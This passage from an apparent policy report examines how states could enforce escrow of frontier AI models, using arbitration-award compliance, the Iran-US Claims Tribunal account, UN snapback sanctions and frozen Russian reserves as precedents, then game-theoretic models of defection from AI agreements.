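Two tribunals hearing claims against Venezuela disagreed about this in 2017, although both investors had filed during the six-month period. The tribunal in *Blue Bank* held that Venezuela could be sued because it was still a member on the filing date, but dismissed the claim for another reason. The tribunal in *Fábrica de Vidrios Los Andes* held that the investor had to accept the offer before Venezuela gave notice, and declined to hear the case.

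Leaving ICSID had no effect on claims that investors had already filed. The American oil company ConocoPhillips filed against Venezuela in 2007 and won more than $8 billion in 2019, seven years after Venezuela left. States that left did not always stop paying, either. Ecuador, which had also left, lost a case to another American oil company, Occidental, in 2012 and agreed in 2016 to pay about $980 million. It rejoined ICSID in 2021.

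### Switching off a sunset clause

The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for twenty years after a member leaves. Italy left at the start of 2016. In 2017 Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim over Italy's refusal of an offshore drilling permit, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it about €190 million. An ICSID committee annulled the award in June 2025 for reasons that concerned one of the arbitrators, not Italy's departure.

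France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2023, and Spain, Britain, the Netherlands and the EU itself followed in 2025. Many of them objected that the treaty protected fossil fuel companies. Its sunset clause lets investors keep suing Spain over existing projects until 2045, unless something overrides the clause.

EU governments have tried to stop the Energy Charter Treaty's sunset clause from applying among themselves. In 2020, 23 of them had already ended their bilateral investment treaties with each other, including the sunset clauses. In June 2024 the EU and all its members except Hungary declared that the Energy Charter Treaty's arbitration clause had never applied between them, and that the sunset clause therefore could not extend it.

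Supporters argue that states can change a treaty they made, at least as it applies between them. Investors reply that the clause exists to protect them from this kind of change, and that the treaty bars later agreements from reducing their protection. Most tribunals have rejected the EU's objection to arbitration between its members. The declaration also does not affect claims by Japanese, Swiss or British investors.

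An escrow beneficiary would have a stronger legal position than these investors. Investors do not sign investment treaties, so governments can try to change the terms without asking them. In the running example, B signs the escrow treaty, so A and C cannot validly remove B's rights without its consent. A and C could still agree to withhold their key shares, and a sunset clause would not physically stop them.

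### How often states pay

Many settlements are confidential, so it is difficult to find out whether a state has paid. ICSID tried to do so for every award issued under its convention by the end of 2021 that ordered a payment, except those that a committee had annulled or was still reviewing. Its staff searched public records and contacted the winners or their lawyers, and obtained information on 151 awards of damages. In 66% of these, the losing side paid voluntarily or reached a settlement. Winners went to court to enforce another 31% and had not yet tried to enforce the rest.

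The paper's best-known figure is that 97% of winners obtained satisfaction. This figure excludes 40 awards whose outcome was still open or unknown, and counts partial payment as success if the winner considered the matter settled.

Strain and colleagues covered rulings against states up to the end of 2020, including cases outside ICSID, and tracked their outcomes until the end of 2022. Sixteen researchers looked for public evidence of payment, and others independently rechecked a tenth of the cases. Of 236 awards of compensation, the state had paid fully or partly in 101 and clearly refused in 10. Tribunal committees or courts had cancelled 17. For the other 108 (46%), the researchers could not establish whether the state had paid.

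Most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from how they treat unknown outcomes. The table shows both studies' results recalculated in the same two ways, leaving out cancelled awards.

| Study | Awards included | Winner at least partly paid or satisfied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSID, all damages awards | 151 | 108 | 72% |
| ICSID, known outcomes only | 111 | 108 | 97% |
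| Strain and colleagues, all awards | 219 | 101 | 46% |
| Strain and colleagues, known outcomes only | 111 | 101 | 91% |

ICSID could ask winners privately, so it learned of some payments that were never made public. But an award that a state has resisted for years is more likely to still be open than one it paid at once, so leaving out open cases makes the record look better than it is. The most defensible estimate for ICSID awards is that at least seven in ten winners eventually get something they accept.

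Compliance looks worse under other definitions. *States Comply Less with Investment Treaty Arbitration Awards* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2023) summarises a report that counts an award as unpaid if the state has started annulment proceedings, although the convention allows them. Strain and colleagues found that someone, usually the state, had tried to cancel the award in 68% of disputes. Most of these attempts failed.

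Payment rates also vary widely between states. Strain and colleagues found evidence of payment in 83% of awards against Argentina, 12% of those against Venezuela and 5% of those against Spain. Larger awards were less likely to be paid, and those above $1 billion were about as likely to go unpaid as to be paid.

### How long it takes and how much winners give up

Neither study gives an average time or discount. Strain and colleagues tried to record payment dates and amounts, but much of that information was missing. Individual cases give some idea of the range, though they may not be representative.

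| Dispute | Award | What the winner accepted | Time from award to deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Resources and Mongolia | $80 million | $70 million | 1 year |
| Karkey and Pakistan | $845 million | Release of its ships and an end to other lawsuits | About 2 years |
| Unión Fenosa and Egypt | $2.01 billion | Restart of its gas plant and a restructuring, with no direct payment | About 2½ years |
| Occidental and Ecuador | $1.77 billion, which a committee later cut to about $1.06 billion | About $980 million | About 3 years |
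| CMS and Argentina | $133 million | Part of a joint settlement at a discount of about 25%, in bonds | About 8 years |

Strain and colleagues describe an award as a new focal point for bargaining. A winner may prefer to receive 75% of the award now rather than undertake a long search for the state's assets, and the state may offer something other than cash. Some companies sell their awards to specialist funds, which often care more about money than about good relations with the government.

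### Why states pay

The usual explanation is that defaulting hurts a state more than paying the award. *Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022) summarises the common view that states pay to protect their reputation with investors and to avoid enforcement in foreign courts. Argentina's behaviour fits this explanation well. In 2012 the United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences over unpaid awards. The following year Argentina settled five awards, including the one to CMS, while trying to regain access to foreign credit.

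The other explanation is that the record makes the system look more effective than it is. Many of the payments are settlements that the winner accepted because full collection looked hopeless. Investors may also avoid expensive claims against governments that seem unlikely to pay, although the many cases against Venezuela suggest that some file anyway.

Spain is the hardest case for the reputation argument. All three major rating agencies raised its credit rating in September 2025, after years of not paying awards. As a rich democracy that borrows from international markets every week, Spain should have a lot to lose, but lenders may see the dispute as a quarrel about EU law that has little to do with whether it repays its bonds. Venezuela, by contrast, had already defaulted on its bonds and had little credit left to protect.

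Each explanation is probably right for some awards. Reputation seems strong enough to make most states pay small and medium sums, but it is much less reliable when an award is very large or the government has a legal excuse that its partners accept. A promise to hand over a frontier model would be among the most valuable a state could make, and A could describe its refusal as a matter of national security.

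### What arbitration has in common with escrow

Once a state has agreed to arbitration or escrow, the process can go ahead without its further consent. A tribunal can rule against A even if A sends no lawyers. Under the 4-of-7 scheme, B, C and the international body can open the file without A's three key shares.

Award enforcement and escrow also both depend on something valuable outside the state's reach. Spain's creditors have judgments against it, and Spain has plenty of property, but most of it is in Spain. Crystallex did better because it found a valuable company in Delaware. An escrow does not rely on that kind of luck because it puts the asset abroad at the start. The government of the country where the asset is held can still interfere, as Belgium and France did when they made seizure harder and the US Treasury did when it held up the Citgo sale.

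A model is easier to obtain as a deposit than money, because A's developer keeps the original. A gives up its exclusive control of the model at release.

A mistaken release would be permanent because B cannot give back weights it has read, whereas courts can often reverse a mistake about money. In February 2020, an Australian court ordered enforcement of the investor Eiser's award against Spain, and an ICSID committee annulled the award that June. If Spain had already paid, it could have demanded the money back. Strain and colleagues found that 12% of annulment attempts at least partly succeeded, so releasing weights before appeals are decided would sometimes cause irreversible errors.

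Hearing every appeal first would also be costly, because models lose value quickly. A $100 million award earning 5% compound interest grows to about $163 million in ten years, but a model worth $100 million today would be worth less than $100,000 by then if it lost half its value every year. An escrow treaty therefore needs conditions that custodians can check in days, such as a date, and should leave harder disputes to a later claim for compensation.

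ICSID could not hear that claim if B's government brought it, because its tribunals deal with disputes between states and foreign investors. The treaty would have to create its own tribunal and require national courts to recognise that tribunal's awards. The tribunal would also have to put a price on a model that nobody had ever sold, unless the parties had fixed the sum in advance. Even then, if A refused to pay, B would have to find property abroad that a court was willing to seize.

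## Money held abroad and sanctions that return automatically

A creditor does not have to search for a state's property if an outsider already holds it when the dispute begins. A treaty can also make a penalty take effect unless someone votes to stop it, so that a state cannot escape it by refusing to cooperate. Iran has faced both. Russia kept much of its reserves with a Belgian company, which has held them immobilised since 2022, although Russia never offered them as security.

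### Iran's security account

In November 1979, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, the United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. Algeria mediated a settlement, the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981, and Iran freed the last 52 hostages the next day. American companies and citizens had filed many claims against Iran in American courts. The accords moved these to a new Iran–US Claims Tribunal in The Hague, where each government appointed three judges and those six chose three more.

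Iran recovered much of its money, but some remained abroad to pay the tribunal's awards. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria*, one of the accords, required the two sides to choose a central bank that would hold the funds in the name of Algeria's central bank and follow Algerian instructions. They chose N.V. Settlement Bank, a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. When the tribunal ruled for an American claimant, the tribunal's president notified Algeria's central bank, which told the Dutch bank to pay, and Iran could not stop the payment.

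In August 1981 the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iranian money to the Dutch bank, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). The bank put $1 billion into the security account and sent the rest to Iran. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly. For example, if the account held $550 million and a $120 million award was paid from it, Iran would have to deposit $70 million. The duty lasted until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had no unpaid awards, and Iran would then get back whatever remained.

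American claimants received about $2.5 billion, far more than the original deposit. Iran covered the difference with new deposits and interest on the account, and for years it restored the balance whenever it fell too low.

On 5 November 1992, after several large awards, the balance dropped to $253.6 million. The Dutch bank notified the parties the same day, but this time Iran did not restore the minimum. The United States wrote to Iran in January 1993 and took the matter to the tribunal that September.

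Iran argued that the account already held enough to cover the remaining private claims, which it estimated at no more than $62 million before interest. The tribunal answered in December 2000 that the accords required $500 million regardless of the value of the remaining claims, and that the two governments could have agreed to let the guarantee shrink over time but had not. It found that Iran had been in breach for eight years but did not order it to pay, because it expected Iran to comply.

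Iran still did not pay, and the United States went back to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the tribunal "requested" Iran to restore the balance, its usual wording for an order, and acknowledged that it had no power to enforce the order. It refused a US request to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran paid, because the accords required it to decide those claims.

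The United States had also proposed paying any awards it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected this in 2000, although one judge would have allowed it, according to a separate opinion the tribunal published. In 1996, the two governments had already agreed to put part of an American settlement payment into the account, but it was too little to restore the minimum balance.

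The failure did little harm to private claimants. By the 2003 hearing, Iran could say that it had paid every award to an American national and that the account still held ample funds. It also promised to add money if an award required it.

The money already deposited was paid out without Iran's help, but adding more depended on Iran's willingness. State A's duty to refresh an escrowed model would have the same weakness. A treaty could let State B withhold something it owes A, such as an annual payment, whenever A misses a deposit, which is the remedy the tribunal denied the United States.

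The arrangement also relied on Algeria and the Netherlands. Their two banks had agreed to run the account only if no tribunal decision could reduce their rights, and only a court in Amsterdam could hear a case against the Dutch bank. If the Dutch government had ordered the bank to stop paying, American claimants would have needed help from a Dutch court. The Netherlands had little reason to interfere, since it was not involved in the dispute and the account held a modest sum.

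### A Security Council vote with the question reversed

In July 2015 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) and lifted the sanctions the Council had imposed between 2006 and 2010. The Western governments wanted a way to restore those sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could veto any new resolution.

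Under the negotiators' solution, any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed Iran was in significant breach. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. That resolution needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. This process, known as snapback, let Britain, France or the United States restore the sanctions alone, and neither Russia nor China could prevent it. The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

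The United States tried to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's other fourteen members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to act on the US notification. In September the Trump administration declared that the sanctions had returned, but hardly any other government applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

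Britain, France and Germany triggered the process on 28 August 2025. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits and restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The Europeans offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides could not agree on terms.

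On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same count. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

Iran argued that the European states could not use the deal's penalty because they had failed to deliver the trade the deal promised and had skipped its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020. Russia and China supported Iran and called the notification invalid. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule and that the Council's sanctions had expired with it.

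Governments therefore disagree about whether the sanctions exist. The EU reinstated them on 29 September, together with its own wider measures, such as a ban on buying Iranian crude oil. Britain and Japan also acted quickly. Turkey, a neighbour that trades heavily with Iran, froze the assets of listed Iranian people and companies within days. Russia and China have refused to apply the measures.

Their refusal also weakened enforcement elsewhere. Under the earlier sanctions, a Security Council committee oversaw enforcement and a panel of experts investigated violations. Russia and China opposed reviving either body, and neither was operating at the end of 2025. Chinese purchases of Iranian oil are poor evidence of a breach, because the UN sanctions never banned them. The American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026 has made it hard to tell how much economic damage the restored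 sanctions did on their own.

The 2025 notification had far more effect than the 2020 one, although both relied on the same text. In 2025, most of the Council accepted that Britain, France and Germany were entitled to use the mechanism, and the governments that accepted this included those of some of the largest economies. Reversing the vote prevented Russia and China from blocking the sanctions in the Council but could not make them enforce the sanctions at home.

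### Russian reserves at Euroclear

Euroclear, based in Brussels, holds securities for banks and governments and settles trades in them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned transactions with Russia's central bank, so Euroclear could not return the bank's reserves. As the bonds among those reserves matured, Euroclear received cash that it could not pay out. Governments froze about €300 billion of Russian reserves worldwide, and most of the European share is at Euroclear.

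At the end of June 2026, sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). They rose to €204 billion by the end of September, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). Roughly €185–190 billion of this belongs to Russia's central bank, and the rest belongs to other sanctioned Russian owners.

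The EU took most of the profit from investing the cash but left the reserves alone. Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026) reports €5 billion in interest on the Russian assets for that year. Euroclear set aside €3.3 billion of this for the EU to spend on Ukraine. By July 2026 it had paid the EU about €6.6 billion in total. Belgium also taxes Euroclear's profits on the money and says it spends the proceeds on Ukraine.

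Until December 2025 the freeze lapsed every six months unless all the EU's governments renewed it, so Hungary or any other member could have released the money by refusing. On 12 December the EU used an emergency economic power that needs only a qualified majority, normally 55% of member states with 65% of the population. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) bans any transfer of the reserves and has no expiry date. The ban is meant to end once Russia has stopped the war and paid reparations, and the situation no longer seriously threatens Europe's economy. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the reserves would now stay frozen even if the EU dropped its other sanctions on Russia.

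As with snapback, the important change was to what happens when governments cannot agree.

| Rule | If governments cannot agree | Who gains from a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2231, after a notification | UN sanctions return | Any permanent Council member that wants sanctions |
| EU freeze before December 2025 | Russia gets its reserves back | Any EU government that wants to release them |
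| EU freeze since December 2025 | The reserves stay frozen | EU governments that want to keep the freeze |

The new rule also limited outsiders' ability to trade away the frozen assets. NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025) described it as a blow to Russian hopes of recovering the money under an American-backed peace plan. Legal scholars objected in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) that the freeze is a foreign policy measure and that the EU had no authority to adopt it under an economic power. If a court agreed, the freeze could lose its legal basis.

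The regulation's preamble asserts that Russia's central bank does not own the cash accumulated at Euroclear and has only a claim against Euroclear. When Russia bought the bonds, it could not have known that European governments would later write this position into law. Anyone who deposits assets abroad depends on the host's future laws as well as those in force on the day of the deposit.

### Belgium's fears and Russia's lawsuits

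The European Commission wanted to go further and lend the cash to Ukraine. At a summit on 18 December 2025, Belgium persuaded the other members to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026), Belgium feared that Russia could win huge damages in court and that the other members would leave Belgium to pay. Belgium says it could support using the money if the plan were legally sound and the others guaranteed to share the risk.

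Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland revived the idea in August 2026 by asking for new work on it. In October the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, told parliament he was certain the Commission would not propose it again, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). He had warned other leaders that even talking about taking the money could have legal consequences.

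Russia's central bank had already sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025. Interfax's *Court upholds Central Bank of Russia's claim for 200 bln euros* (2026) reported that the court held closed hearings, which Euroclear's lawyers opposed. On 15 May 2026 the court ordered Euroclear to pay 18.17 trillion roubles, or about €200 billion, and it soon made the ruling immediately enforceable. Euroclear lost its appeal on 16 July. Its core capital is about €9.2 billion, less than a twentieth of the judgment.

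EU law does not recognise the ruling, so Russia would have to collect outside the EU. Landauro's *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim* named China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as places where the central bank might try. By the end of June the bank had taken no steps to collect, but Euroclear had asked a Belgian court to block enforcement. In July the rating agency Fitch judged the legal and liquidity risks to Euroclear remote over the next 12 to 18 months.

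The EU then changed the law to protect its custodian. Since 23 July, European courts have been able to bar claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU, according to Kommersant's *ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС* (2026). Such an order may not deter the central bank much, because its assets in Europe are already frozen.

In September Russia's central bank challenged an EU regulation that blocks its claim, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). It has also asked a court in Brussels, where Euroclear is based, to send a bailiff to the company's headquarters for documents that might show it helped write the July changes. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) says the court will hear arguments in February and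 March 2027.

Euroclear would break EU law if it returned the reserves, but by keeping them it risks losing property in countries friendly to Russia. Sanctions and Russian countermeasures cost it €146 million directly in the first half of 2026. In November it warned that international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law, according to Vedomosti's *Euroclear предупредил об угрозе оттока инвестиций из Европы из-за активов РФ* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, because it earns money from foreign deposits.

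Almost five years after the invasion, Russia cannot withdraw the reserves and Ukraine cannot spend them. The EU decides what happens to the money because Euroclear is based there.

### If a neutral host refuses

In the seven-share example, A's deposit would work much like Iran's. With a threshold of four, B, neutral State C and the international body can release the model without A only if all three take part. C could therefore stop the release by doing what the EU did. C's parliament could pass an emergency law banning the transfer of key shares to B until some dispute ended, and the file would stay locked while the law remained in force. If the international body had its headquarters in C, C's government might be able to reach the body's share too.

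C would have less to gain from the deposit than Europe has from Russia's cash, because an encrypted file earns no interest and C cannot read it. But B needs C's share, so C's government might demand something in return, or it might give in to A's threats. A could also copy Russia and sue C's custodian in A's own courts, then go after the custodian's property in countries friendly to A. A bank with branches around the world would be easier to hurt than a small institution that operates only in C.

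Automatic release would not remove this dependence. The treaty could reverse the vote, as Resolution 2231 did, so that the custodians must release the model on the agreed date unless all the parties vote to postpone it. A could not then block the release by withholding consent. But suppose A accuses B of opening a sealed device and declares that it no longer owes B the model. If C accepts A's argument, as Russia and China accepted Iran's, C will keep its share even if the treaty's release date has arrived.

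Disagreement of this kind would damage an escrow more than it damaged the sanctions. The EU and Japan can apply sanctions that still put some pressure on Iran even if Russia and China ignore them, but B gets no part of the model if it receives only three of the four shares it needs.

The Algiers Accords suggest a better trigger. The tribunal's president sent a notice to Algeria's central bank, which carried it out with the Dutch bank. The Dutch bank did not have to ask dozens of governments whether Iran owed the money. An escrow treaty could likewise name one official whose certificate the custodians must accept. The custodians could also keep their shares in modules that release them on the agreed date without further instructions. C would then have to send someone to stop its module, instead of doing nothing, and the other parties could more easily see who had blocked the release.

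The scheme needs spare shares in other countries to survive an actual refusal. Designers could use the larger scheme of nine shares and a threshold of five, with three shares for A, two for B and one for each of four neutral hosts. The table assumes that A contributes nothing.

| Neutral hosts that refuse | Seven shares, four needed | Nine shares, five needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 available, file opens | 6 available, file opens |
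| One | 3 available, file stays locked | 5 available, file opens |
| Two | 2 available, file stays locked | 4 available, file stays locked |

The larger scheme also gives A slightly better protection against early release, because B would need the help of three neutral hosts instead of two. But the benefit disappears if both new shares go to C, because one government could then withhold three shares and leave B with only three of the five it needs.

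Placing the neutral shares in four different countries may not be enough either. The EU's regulation of December 2025 applied in all 27 member states from the same day, including any that had voted against it. If all four neutral hosts were EU members, a single EU decision could freeze every neutral share.

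## When breaking the escrow pays

A determined state can probably open or disable any lock in the escrow if it has enough time. The lock can still work if breaking the agreement would leave that state worse off than keeping it. Researchers have built simple models of this choice, but the payoffs are assumptions, so the exact results matter less than how sensitive they are to those assumptions.

### A model with two rival states

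Aarne and Petrie imagine two states that have agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead. If the other state discovers the breach, it drops the limits too, and an unrestricted race begins. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement first if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe. The model sets the value of continued cooperation at 1, so a U(W) of 2 makes winning worth twice as much.
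- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or losing control of the AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to break the agreement wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

The left side is the value a state can expect from breaking the agreement, and the 1 on the right is the value of keeping it. A catastrophe and losing the race are each worth 0.

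In Aarne and Petrie's example, cooperating is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, times the chance of winning, so cooperation holds as long as that chance is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.56. A state whose rival reacted immediately would have roughly an even chance of winning, so even a small head start could push it past 0.56. If winning is worth more than about 2.2, even odds are enough to make breaking the agreement worthwhile.

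The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. A state that mainly wants to keep what it has might set the value only slightly above 1, but one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might set it from 2 to 10. The 10% risk draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that. But a government's decision would depend on what its leaders believed, and they might consider the risk much smaller.

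Under the inequality, a risk above 1 − 1/U(W) would deter even a state that was certain to win. This threshold is 33% for a prize of 1.5 and 50% for a prize of 2. Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/U(W), apparently by mistake. They consider it unrealistic that such a state would be deterred, because it could give up some of its lead to make development safer.

### If losing is better than catastrophe

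The model's most doubtful assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. The table shows how the limit on the first defector's chance of winning changes if losing has some value and the risk of catastrophe is still 10%.

| Value of losing | Limit if winning is worth 1.5 | Limit if winning is worth 2 |
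|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

If the prize is 2, a state that could tolerate defeat would take the gamble at even odds. A country with nuclear weapons might believe it could tolerate defeat, since its weapons would still protect it from invasion if it lost.

A state that prefers to cooperate may still break the agreement if it expects its rival to do so, because the first to defect is more likely to win. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each state and breaking the agreement alone is worth 0.88. If both states break it at once, each gets 0.68, but a state that keeps it while its rival breaks it gets only 0.47. With these values, breaking the agreement is the better choice if the rival is more than about 38% likely to break it.

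Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that two states would fail to cooperate for this reason alone, because they could talk to each other. Talking would help less if neither state could check what the other was doing, so inspections can be useful even when nobody is cheating.

### A lock that weakens with time

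In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assigns a separate payoff to the losing side and adds the cost of monitoring. A leading country and a follower agree to pause AI development. In the main example, each side gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, 1.0 from a race, and 0.6 from waiting while the rival advances. A cheater gains 0.7 if its advance goes unanswered but loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, because a race follows. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

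Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection. But with a 32% chance of detection, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so this level of monitoring would be dangerous if a government misjudged its own interests.

The required monitoring also rises during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later advances faster. A follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. By month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

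Gan says that no evidence guides the example's main values, so these dates are not forecasts. But they suggest that an escrow meant to keep a model or cluster idle needs regular reassessment. A lock that gave other states enough time to respond when it was installed might not do so two years later, even if nobody had touched it.

### Why binding rules can be less stable

The model can illustrate Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification over rules that the chips enforce. A state that escapes such rules faces rivals that are still bound, which raises its chance of winning. Suppose the first defector has a 60% chance of winning under verification and an 80% chance under binding rules. With a prize of 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 0.81 under verification and 1.08 under binding rules, so only the verified agreement holds. A chance as high as 80% is more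 likely if the state has a software flaw that works on every chip than if it must open them one by one. Aarne and Petrie warn that fear of being left behind could lead important states to reject binding rules altogether.

The main argument for binding rules is that the sudden collapse of a verified agreement could set off a more dangerous race. But in the model, that danger also makes states less willing to start a race, which weakens the argument. If the risk of catastrophe under verification were 30% instead of 10%, breaking the agreement would be worth only 0.63.

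But deterrence can fail, and the higher risk then becomes a real danger. Suppose a verified agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing and each collapse has a 30% chance of causing catastrophe, for an overall risk of 3%. If binding rules have a 20% chance of failing but only a 10% chance of catastrophe when they do, the overall risk is 2%, so the rules would be safer even though they are more likely to fail.

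### How long a seizure can take

For a single escrowed asset, a simpler calculation is enough. Suppose State B is considering seizing a model that is worth 100 today and loses half its value each year. B has an 80% chance of opening the model, and would lose 40 from the attempt and other states' retaliation whether or not it opens the model.

| Time needed to open the lock | Expected value of the model | Gain after costs |
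|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 |
| 6 months | 57 | 17 |
| 1 year | 40 | 0 |
| 2 years | 20 | −20 |

B gains from seizure only if it can open the lock in less than a year. If costs and retaliation rise to 60, the limit falls to about five months, and if they fall to 20, it rises to two years. At a cost of 40, an attack that took 260 days, the estimate for a large cluster, would still bring a small gain.

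How quickly the asset loses value matters just as much. If the parties escrowed a model because it could help someone design a weapon, it might take five years to lose half its value. B could then spend almost five years breaking the escrow and still gain.

B must also compare seizure with waiting for the lawful release. Suppose the release is due in a year, when the model will be worth 50, and B would lose its right to the model by attacking. Seizing the model in six months would gain B 17. Waiting is better if B believes the chance of State A delivering is above about one-third. Any sign that A plans to block the release therefore makes seizure more attractive.

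### Why delay helps a state that blocks

By the same calculation, blocking can still be profitable. Suppose A gains whatever B loses by waiting, but loses 40 to retaliation. If A blocks the release for a year, the model B receives is worth 50 instead of 100, so A gains 50 and comes out 10 ahead. Blocking becomes profitable after about nine months. A comes out 35 ahead with a two-year block and 60 ahead with a permanent one.

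A stronger enclosure makes this worse for B, because B cannot open it to take what A has promised. Faster progress in AI also helps A. If models lost half their value every six months, seizure would be worthwhile only if B could finish within six months, but blocking would be worthwhile after less than five months.

Fearon's work on war explains why A might sign in good faith and later prefer to block. Two states can go to war even when both would prefer a peaceful bargain, because one of them cannot commit to keeping it. A rising power may promise to be generous later, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger.

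In a version of Fearon's model, suppose A and B divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and both value each future year at 90% of the one before it. A's chance of winning a war will rise from 40% this year to 70% next year, and a war would lower B's payoff by 2. If B fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning a stream of benefits worth 10, so its expected payoff is 6 − 2 = 4. If B waits, A can demand 90% of the benefit from next year on, because B would then do no better by fighting. Even if A gave B the whole benefit this year, peace would be worth only 1.9 to B.

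*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that states will attack before a rival develops it. Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid such an attack by giving away some of its future strength in advance. An escrow could do this if it put A's model beyond A's control while B was still strong. But if A can block the release later, the escrow gives B little reassurance when it signs.

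### Reciprocal deposits and hostages

A treaty can try to make breaking the escrow less profitable for both states. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argues that parties need binding promises whenever an agreement leaves either of them an incentive to cheat. He notes that people once exchanged hostages for this purpose. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguishes these reciprocal safeguards from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage.

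B could deposit something that A wants, such as money or the right to use data centres in B, and the custodians could release both deposits on the same day. If A blocked its own deposit for two years, it would lose B's. To remove the profit of 35 in the example, B's deposit would have to be worth at least 35 to A. The two deposits would also need separate controls, so that A could not use the same key shares to block its own deposit and collect B's.

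If both states have frontier models, each could deposit one in escrow. But a state that broke the agreement would lose only the secrecy of its model, because it could still use the original.

Vulnerable equipment can also serve as a hostage. Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) compared a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a possible version for AI in *Verification for International AI Governance*. States would develop new models only in large data centres at known locations, but could run finished ones in mobile containers that rivals could not easily find. A state that began to leave the agreement would put its development sites at risk. Its military could keep using the models in the containers, so a rival would have less to gain from striking first. The proposal is highly speculative, and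 a data centre at a known location is also exposed to enemies outside the treaty.

### Releasing the asset in parts

Schelling also recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps. If two parties each promise to give a million dollars to charity if the other does too, either may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep its own money. If they take turns making small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment, and each has a reason to keep the deal going.

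Compute is easy to divide this way. A could permanently unlock 1,000 of B's 10,000 chips at a time, and B could pay after each batch. Half a model file is useless, so A would have to release complete older models first. The last instalment needs some other protection, because A has no later payment to lose by withholding it.

Another difficulty Fearon identifies is that some concessions increase the recipient's power to demand more. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939 partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to the Winter War. A might likewise fear that an early model would help B build its own frontier models and bargain harder over the rest.

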